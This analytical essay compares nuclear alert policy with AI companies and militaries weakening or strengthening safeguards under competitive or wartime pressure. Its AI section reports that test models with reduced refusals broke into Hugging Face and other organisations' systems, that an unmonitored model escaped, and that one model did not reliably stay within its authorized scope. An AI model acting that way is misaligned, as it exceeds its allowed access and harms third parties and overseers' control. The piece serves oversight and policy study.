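India and Pakistan have long come close to what advocates of de-alerting want. In Arms Control Wonk's *De-alerting and De-legitimization* (2011), the analyst Michael Krepon wrote that they normally kept warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft, and perhaps kept the nuclear cores apart from the rest of each warhead. With weapons stored this way, someone who stole a missile would not have a nuclear weapon, and nobody could launch a nuclear strike within minutes of a false alarm.

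In a crisis, crews may have to assemble warheads, drive them to the launchers and attach them, probably at night and under threat of air attack. A road accident with a warhead or an ambush of the convoy could not happen without the alert, so it passes the removal test. Krepon described Pakistan's choice between keeping warheads in storage, where India can more easily find and bomb them, and moving them, which makes them easier for attackers inside the country to reach. Internal attack was a realistic threat, since commandos with inside help had attacked Pakistan's army headquarters in 2009 and a naval base in 2011, and each attack took about 18 hours to defeat.

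Both governments also change readiness to send a signal, partly to draw Washington into managing the crisis. Krepon thought the signals were familiar to everyone involved but could be exaggerated or misunderstood. He called de-alerting a "weak remedy" for the region because its forces were already off alert and the danger arose when they moved.

Storing weapons apart may still be the safer choice overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes a quiet day one tenth as dangerous as it would be with weapons always ready, and that a country has ten days of crisis a year. The saving over 355 quiet days is

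$$355\times 0.9\approx 320$$

days' worth of the always-ready risk. Storage is then the better policy unless the move out of storage makes each crisis day more than about 33 times as dangerous as it would be for a force that was ready all along. The comparison counts all accidents equally, though, and an explosion on a crisis day is much more likely to start a war.

The two countries fought from 7 to 10 May 2025. On the last day Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, then said no meeting had taken place. Later that month General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, Pakistan's most senior officer, told Reuters there had been no move towards nuclear weapons. There is no public confirmation that either country took warheads out of storage or attached them to missiles.

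Rumours spread online that India had hit a nuclear store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. The Indian Air Force denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan.

If the official accounts are right, two nuclear states fought for four days without starting the transition that Krepon feared. That counts against the idea that a crisis automatically sends stored weapons onto the roads. But governments have good reasons to hide such movements, and a longer war might have forced the transition. Storing warheads separately is also becoming harder, because India now sends missile submarines on patrol, and they need their warheads aboard to be useful.

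### Alert policy in 2025 and 2026

American bombers are still off alert. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026) confirmed in January that they do not carry nuclear weapons from day to day. Reports to the contrary have circulated before, and one prompted The War Zone's *No, the USAF Hasn't Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert* while James Mattis was defence secretary.

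In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress proposed preparing to put part of the future bomber fleet on "continuous alert status". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Posture Commission Report Calls for Broad Nuclear Buildup*, the commission wanted this ready by the time the new B-21 bomber was fully operational. Some Air Force officials have said that a continuous alert would strain staff and bases. Congress had earlier asked for a study of the costs of a bomber alert if the United States gave up its land-based missiles. Everstine (2021), in *US Could Put Bombers Back on Alert*, reported that the head of Strategic Command had also linked a bomber alert to the loss of those missiles in a warning.

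A standing bomber alert would spare crews the rush to load weapons in a crisis, but it would bring back the everyday loading risks that Bush ended in 1991.

The Air Force is also making its forces easier to expand. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. That month The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* (2026) reported that, if ordered, the Air Force could equip every B-52 to carry nuclear weapons and put several warheads on each ICBM. Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* adds that 30 of the 76 B-52s could carry only conventional weapons at the time, and that nobody had formally decided to change this. Neither step would raise the alert level, but more nuclear bombers would mean more weapons to load in a crisis, and several warheads on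 each missile would bring back the incentive to strike first.

Political leaders have meanwhile sent signals that are hard to interpret. On 1 August 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered two "nuclear submarines" to move after remarks by former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev. He did not say whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered. General Davis told the Senate that Russia had said in December 2025 that it had moved nuclear weapons to Belarus. That shortens the distance to some targets, but it does not show that Russia raised the readiness of its long-range forces.

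Rehearsal is the remedy governments use most. Since 2020 American bomber crews have practised operating from more bases, including civilian airfields, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that they regularly practise loading nuclear weapons. Strategic Command also exercises its nuclear forces every year. The latest exercise, described in Defence24's *Global Thunder 27* (2026), began on 22 October 2026 and combined command-post work with field operations. Like SAC's Global Shield, such an exercise can expose conflicts between plans before a real alert does.

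An exercise can alarm a rival too, as Able Archer may have done. International Business Times UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* reports that US European Command told the public to expect more bomber flights and said the exercise was not a response to any country or current event. The command could not give that assurance in a real alert, and the Russian officers watching the bombers would know that.

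## Do AI companies under competitive pressure loosen safeguards in the same way?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems face a version of the always/never problem. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google compete to release the best *model*, the trained program behind such a product. Each wants its model ready before a rival's, but also wants it never to help with a serious attack or do serious damage by itself. Another month of testing helps prevent such harm but delays the release.

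### What would count as an alert in a company

An alert starts with an order on a known date, changes what people do and which checks they perform, and then ends. A company has gone on alert in this sense if its leaders declare, or a written rule triggers, a special state of work, and some safeguard is weaker until that state ends. Long hours alone don't qualify. An AI company's safeguards include tests before release, training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, software that monitors a model's actions, and barriers that keep a model off the internet while staff test it.

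The removal test needs a small change to apply to companies. It takes away the special state but keeps the competition, whereas the nuclear version takes away the alert but keeps the crisis. Even if an incident passes the test, competition may not be the cause, because companies also suspend safeguards for reasons unrelated to rivals.

### The code red and the shorter tests

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". He was worried about Google's Gemini 3. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that some staff moved temporarily to other teams and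 that there were daily calls. The aim was to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer more kinds of question.

This looks like an alert because it had a name, a date and a change in people's duties. But press accounts of the memo list delayed products and no dropped safety checks. OpenAI put off advertising and agents for shopping and health. Delaying the agents may even have lowered the risk for a while, since they would have acted on users' behalf.

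*OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' to Refocus ChatGPT*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Altman also wrote that a new reasoning model was due the following week. If OpenAI had cut tests to bring that date forward, the code red would have weakened a safeguard. But the article mentions only a planned release, so the removal test can't be applied.

An earlier episode, which nobody called an emergency, offers better evidence of a weakened check. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers at the company also claimed that it no longer tested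 rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter. The reports link the change to OpenAI's competition with its rivals.

How much protection the shorter tests cost depends on how fast they find problems. The formula that Barrett and colleagues used for unexplained warnings can illustrate this. If a hidden problem takes $y$ weeks to find on average, the chance that testers have still not found it after $w$ weeks is $e^{-w/y}$. Suppose, with an invented number, that $y$ is four weeks. Then

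$$e^{-26/4}\approx 0.0015 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-1/4}\approx 0.78.$$

Six months of tests would miss about 1 in 700 such problems, and one week would miss about three in four. But if better tools found the same problems in two days on average, a week of tests would miss only 3 percent.

OpenAI did claim to be changing its tools. Four days after the newspaper's report, it published the second version of its rules for models that could cause severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI can now release better models more often, and so needs tests that can keep up. Every model the rules cover goes through automated tests. If the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, wants more evidence, slower studies follow, with outside experts or laboratory work. The new tests may therefore have been quicker, weaker or both. Either way, OpenAI had not declared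 a special state, and none of these reports mentions a date for returning to the old schedule, so the shorter tests had apparently become normal.

### Rules that allow a company to loosen

The same framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. These are the rules for cybersecurity, in condensed form.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws | Security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
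| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for this level |

OpenAI adds safeguards as its risk level rises, whereas a higher alert on the DEFCON scale removes several. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". The scales differ because checks slow a nuclear force's response to an enemy, while OpenAI's levels measure the danger of its own product, which checks reduce.

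The exception is the framework's *competitor clause*, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a rival. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world and limited what its own safeguards could achieve.

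To loosen its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had earlier promised to release no model above "medium" risk, but under the new policy it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause is somewhat narrower than that summary, because it permits weaker safeguards but still requires some.

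Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. Two companies with this clause protect their models at 9, and a third company without it releases a model at 3. The first two may both drop to just above 3. They cannot then cite each other to justify going lower, because each has to stay above the rival it cites. The clause therefore can't cause an endless race downwards, but it lets the least careful company determine how far the others may drop.

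The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If five companies each add 4 percent to the existing risk and each considers that too little to matter, together they add 20 percent.

It may also be hard to confirm what a rival has done. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Outsiders can test a company's public products but can't see its internal monitoring. If OpenAI's own clause is read strictly, the company could seldom be sure enough to use it.

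OpenAI's main statements on safeguards between August and November 2026 describe additions and no adjustment of this kind. So far the clause is like an alert plan that nobody has ordered into effect. If OpenAI ever invoked it, the weaker safeguard would be a good candidate for the removal test, since OpenAI would otherwise have kept the stronger one.

A nuclear alert suspends a rule and later restores it, but Anthropic removed a rule from its written policy with no date for its return. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* later quoted the chief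 executive, Dario Amodei, arguing against stopping in general. He called it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. That argument might justify removing the pledge.

### Tests that switch a safeguard off

A safety test can resemble a nuclear alert more closely than an emergency memo does. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said it had been testing the models' skill at cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". OpenAI had thus deliberately and temporarily turned off part of a safeguard that normally protects the public.

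Lowering the refusals had a reasonable purpose, because if a model refuses to attack a computer, testers don't learn whether it could. Under OpenAI's framework, testers are therefore supposed to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model by using a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". The decision to lower the refusals seems to have followed from this standing rule, written more than a year earlier, and not from an emergency order. Perrow's argument that safety measures can create new kinds of accident fits this case well, as it does the case of the armed bomber that was meant to show whether Thule had survived.

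According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as its employees' use of the newest models and the largest training runs. According to the summary at the head of The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

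The removal test gives different results for these two gaps. Without the test mode, the models would have had their normal refusals. But refusals are trained behavior and can fail, so some attacks of this kind might still have got through, and the case for a new pathway is tentative. The gap in monitoring would have existed anyway, because it was part of OpenAI's everyday practice.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that three organizations were affected and described the tests as misconfigured. If so, someone set up a barrier wrongly rather than deciding to remove it, and that kind of accident can happen at any level of competitive pressure.

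These things could have gone wrong at both companies without competition. A monopolist would also want to know what its model could do, and would reduce the model's refusals to test it. Competition is a more plausible cause of the gap in monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company short of computing power and in a hurry has a reason to monitor only the runs that worry it most. But this is a guess about motive, and OpenAI's own account cites its judgement of the risks and doesn't mention its rivals.

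Neither case therefore clearly shows what the theory would suggest, which is a company weakening a safeguard because of competitive pressure. OpenAI was under obvious competitive pressure during the code red, but it is not known to have weakened a safeguard then. It had certainly weakened one in the July test, but the known reason was measurement.

### Companies that slowed down

AI companies can tighten safeguards even under competitive pressure. In the second half of 2026, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

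In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and later said that the hold lasted until 28 August. Besides the incident, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It wrote that the stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays".

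Under one of the August measures, monitoring software that detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts three teams at once. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. NORAD's crisis rules, by contrast, could turn an unexplained failure into a sign of attack. An AI company that stops a run by mistake loses time and money but can start again the next day, while a nuclear force facing a possible attack has no such safe option.

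But the rule gets harder to keep as false alarms multiply, because engineers who have stopped ten runs over false alarms will want a higher threshold for stopping the next one.

OpenAI paused again in September after another incident in training, according to the Press Trust of India. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it later said came "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that this model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company was holding the model back until it met OpenAI's safety standards. By then OpenAI trained its most advanced models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model could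 advance to the next stage.

Anthropic joined in on 30 November. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. He wanted better security for the model and more evidence that it would behave as intended. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and longer if progress was not good enough by January. He wrote that no incident had prompted it.

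Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of the lead. WPXI reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace is steady, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, though, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost progress.

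These actions required sacrifices under strong competition, which counts against any claim that a race can only weaken safeguards. They fit high reliability theory, but OpenAI first paused after an actual failure, not a near miss. By then, its models had damaged another company's security.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The announcement came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The blogger still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

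*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI's written rules also fell behind its models. In 2025 it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it promised a revision. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level and still linked to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI did require stronger safeguards for Astra, so its practice was ahead of its rules in this case.

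### Sudden alert or slow drift?

Unlike any alert, the reported cut in testing time and the loss of Anthropic's pledge had become the new normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process in the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and named it the *normalization of deviance*. People depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the norm, even if nobody is reckless or dishonest.

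Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in this way. They base the argument on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, and find four mechanisms at work:

- Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof. NASA's engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights. On the night before the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe, where once others would have had to prove that it was safe.
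- Past success gives false assurance. Each shuttle that came back with damaged seals made the next approval easier.
- Divisions within an organization keep information from the people who need it. At Three Mile Island, operators had dealt with small faults informally for years and seldom reported them.
- Outside oversight loses its independence. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers.

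The paper finds all four in AI companies. The companies race to release models before their rivals, they treat good test results as proof of safety, their safety researchers resign publicly, and they write and enforce their own rules.

The paper does not measure any of this, and has no count of tests, delays or overruled objections at any AI company. Its three cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organizations under similar pressure drift and recover. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Of the four works they cite for the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted in AI development, three were published between 2014 and 2018, years before the present race between chatbots began. OpenAI's rules of late 2026 contradict the claim, at least on paper, since a model now needs a favourable review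 to advance and an unexplained alarm stops the work.

They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that policy revisions and resignations would be expected whether companies were drifting or learning under difficult conditions, so "consistency is not proof". They propose telling the two apart by what prompts companies to change their rules. Companies that are learning should change them when new safety information arrives, while companies that are drifting should loosen them when rivals make a move. This test makes their theory easier to refute than Perrow's.

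The events above allow a rough version of that test.

| Date | Change | Direction | What it responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly shortens safety tests | Looser | Competition, according to press reports |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Looser, with conditions | The possibility of less careful rivals |
| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a code red | No known change | Gemini 3 |
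| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser | Concern about falling behind rivals |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI pauses work and expands monitoring | Tighter | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter | Another incident and internal tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Tighter | No incident, according to Amodei |

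The table shows both patterns. The three looser changes are connected with competition, and two of the three tighter ones followed new information about danger. Companies may drift toward looser safeguards until something goes wrong, then learn from it and tighten them, but seven events at two companies are far too few to establish that. A researcher could also reasonably score OpenAI's April 2025 framework as looser, because it contained the competitor clause, or as tighter, because it made an AI system's ability to speed up AI research a separate category that OpenAI had to track.

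The removal test is little help with drift because there is no single order to take away. Suppose a company starts with 26 weeks of tests and cuts the time by a fifth with each new model. No manager ever makes a drastic decision, yet after fifteen models the tests take less than a week:

$$26\times 0.8^{15}\approx 0.9.$$

Someone who removed only the latest cut would get back about a day and a half of testing and conclude that it hardly mattered.

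Drift may be harder to notice than an alert. A bomber crew that works 36 hours with armed weapons knows that conditions are abnormal, and its commander expects to return to DEFCON 4. Engineers who joined a company after the cuts have no earlier schedule to compare with the current one. But drift leaves time to notice and correct it, and it doesn't put many untried arrangements into effect at once.

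A company can also be in both situations. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during a temporary test mode, but the lack of monitoring was routine. In the Navy's Pacific fleet, auditors found the gradual loosening by counting expired training certificates two years before the collisions. An AI company could similarly track the days of testing before each release, the share of tool-using runs it monitors, and the number of exceptions managers grant. Publishing those figures regularly would show whether the safeguards of late 2026 survive a rival's next strong release.

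## Does wartime pressure do the same to military AI?

Armed forces relax their safeguards more formally than AI companies do. Their rules specify which checks can be waived, by whom and when, and some of their weapons have special modes for defending against heavy attacks. The removal test therefore suits military AI better, because the waiver or wartime mode can be removed while the war stays the same.

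### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. They must confirm that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon stops or requests instructions if it can't keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that the services have tested it under realistic conditions.

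One sentence in the directive lets any of the officials who conduct the review ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, so an official who would otherwise have to approve a weapon can ask for an indefinite waiver instead.

Even with a waiver, the services must test hardware and software rigorously, have lawyers review the weapon, and design it so that people can exercise judgement over its use. But the senior officials also check that the services have done this work, so with a waiver, a service in a hurry has to satisfy fewer people outside the service with its test results.

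One exemption from the review covers autonomous weapons that defend bases or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" under an operator's supervision. A Patriot missile battery used against incoming missiles would probably qualify, although Patriots caused the best-known accidents of this kind.

No use of the waiver has been publicly confirmed. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for any that did. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new text, officials would not identify any weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* now requires the secretary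 of defense to notify the defence committees, but not the public, of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the system and the duration.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days, by early September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the department's plans for autonomous weapons in December without mentioning a new version.

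In a letter dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace and asked how the department would reduce the danger to its own troops if a revision compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an adversary could trigger a friendly-fire incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system, in the hope that the host country would then expel US forces. This differs from the danger theorists fear in a nuclear alert, that an adversary will misread what it sees, because Gallego's adversary would understand the new weakness and exploit it.

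### A wartime approach in the 2026 strategy

On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that applies to all weapons, whereas a waiver applies to one at a time. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to treat military AI as a race and to approach risk "as if we were at war". His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, certification, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks.

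In the strategy's most quoted sentence, Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Press quotations vary because he used slightly different words in a speech at SpaceX that month, referring to the risks to national security of moving too slowly and the "impacts" of imperfect alignment. He doesn't define alignment in the memo. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If he meant it that way, he was accepting some misbehaviour by AI in order to move faster. But he may partly have meant agreement among the department's own offices, since the surrounding sentences in the memo are about cycle times and he complained about slow committees just before the similar line in the speech.

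The practical instructions are clearer. They require the head of research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's official account of the speech quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers, including test and evaluation, are "now treated as operational risks". Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive even the tests that the directive's own waiver does not cover. Some tests would remain because Congress requires them by statute. It is also unclear whether the board could overrule a directive signed by a more senior official.

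The strategy also calls for the newest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. If a hidden problem takes four weeks to find on average, the invented figure used earlier for OpenAI's tests, 30 days of testing would miss it about a third of the time:

$$e^{-30/28}\approx 0.34.$$

Installation would also take up much of the month. The military could rely partly on the developer's own tests, but a company that tests a chatbot for the public has little reason to test it on targeting.

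Hegseth removed another check when he ordered contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI. Suppliers had until then set their own limits, which the department did not control. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

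Like a nuclear alert, the strategy has a date and a written order, but it has no set end. It calls for wartime habits for "the foreseeable future", so its exceptions are likely to become routine, as they did at the AI companies. Applying the removal test requires a list of what the board has waived, but the public accounts describe only the board's powers.

### Which checks have become shorter?

A more detailed memo, dated 28 September 2026, covers defences against drones. It is not specific to AI, but these weapons, like the Patriot, have to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones within seconds. Under the memo, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials must grant interim approval while the paperwork continues.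 No service may repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

Most of this could be done safely, since a duplicated review may add little. The rule about refusals is more worrying because an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, while approval apparently requires none. NASA's managers shifted the burden of proof in a similar way the night before the *Challenger* launch. However, the memo does not change the rules for using the weapons in operations.

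In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of new weapons, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant work and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Under Directive 3000.09, the office judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards and decides what further tests a changed weapon needs. That work is likely to grow because AI weapons change with each software update, and the office now has fewer people to do it. The stated reason for the cut was economy, so the end of a war would not reverse it.

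The GAO, which had found the Navy's expired training certificates, examined Pentagon AI projects in October 2026. It surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in use. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Without an earlier count for comparison, we can't tell whether these gaps have grown since the strategy.

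Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by 1 October 2027. According to Vincent, the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. A single headquarters for scattered drone programmes could jointly test systems that the services now test separately. It could also introduce many new arrangements at once, on a one-year schedule.

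### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

No public record connects an accident to these recent changes. The best-documented wartime accidents with an automated weapon happened more than twenty years ago and involved the Patriot, a US Army air defence system. It has a radar, missile launchers and a computer that classifies what the radar detects. Its crew can approve each shot, or switch to an automatic mode in which the computer fires unless they stop it.

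On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. Both men aboard died. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, summarized in 2004, found that the battery's computer had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew thought the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

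The battery had also gone to war without its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. That night a computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because Patriot radars close together were interfering with each other. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, which was meant only to prepare for a decision on whether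 to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, praised the Patriot's defence against Iraqi missiles but criticized the means of identifying aircraft, the links between air defence units, and a largely automatic operating method. That method suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

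Those numbers explain much of the danger. If the computer mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would report 41 false missiles, more than four for every real one. To report fewer false missiles than real ones, it would have to make the mistake less often than once in

$$\frac{41{,}000}{9}\approx 4{,}600$$

sorties. In a war with as many enemy missiles as friendly flights, the same computer with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be right about nearly every missile it reported. Automatic fire was therefore a reasonable design for one war and a poor one for the other. The calculation is only a sketch, since many of the sorties never came near a Patriot and some passed several.

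The incidents match four of the five mechanisms that nuclear alerts set in motion.

| Mechanism | In the Patriot cases | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter coupling between warning and weapon | Automatic fire, and about a minute to judge the Tornado | Strong |
| Removal of checks | No approval needed in automatic mode, and crews trained to trust the computer | Strong |
| Untested arrangements | A battery without its communications equipment, and standby launchers combined with automatic mode | Strong |
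| Contact between unfamiliar units | Aircraft flying home past batteries that had no full picture of the airspace | Good |
| The adversary's response | Iraqi missile attacks made a false missile believable | Weak, because Iraq was not reacting to the batteries' readiness |

In the same week as the Tornado incident, an aircraft also mistakenly attacked a Patriot battery. The F-16 pilot's instruments indicated that a hostile radar had locked on to his aircraft, so he fired at the battery and damaged its radar.

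The removal test gives different results for the two shootdowns. In Scharre's account, the F/A-18 was lost because the battery was in automatic mode, the only mode in which readying the launchers was enough to fire them. This is a new pathway, though a firm judgement would need the battery's records. In the Tornado case, people approved the shot that killed the crew. A false classification, a failed identification system and frightened operators could have coincided in wartime without the hurried deployment. Better links would have made the mistake less likely, so haste seems to have raised the risk of an accident through an old pathway.

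### Normal accidents or a fixable fault?

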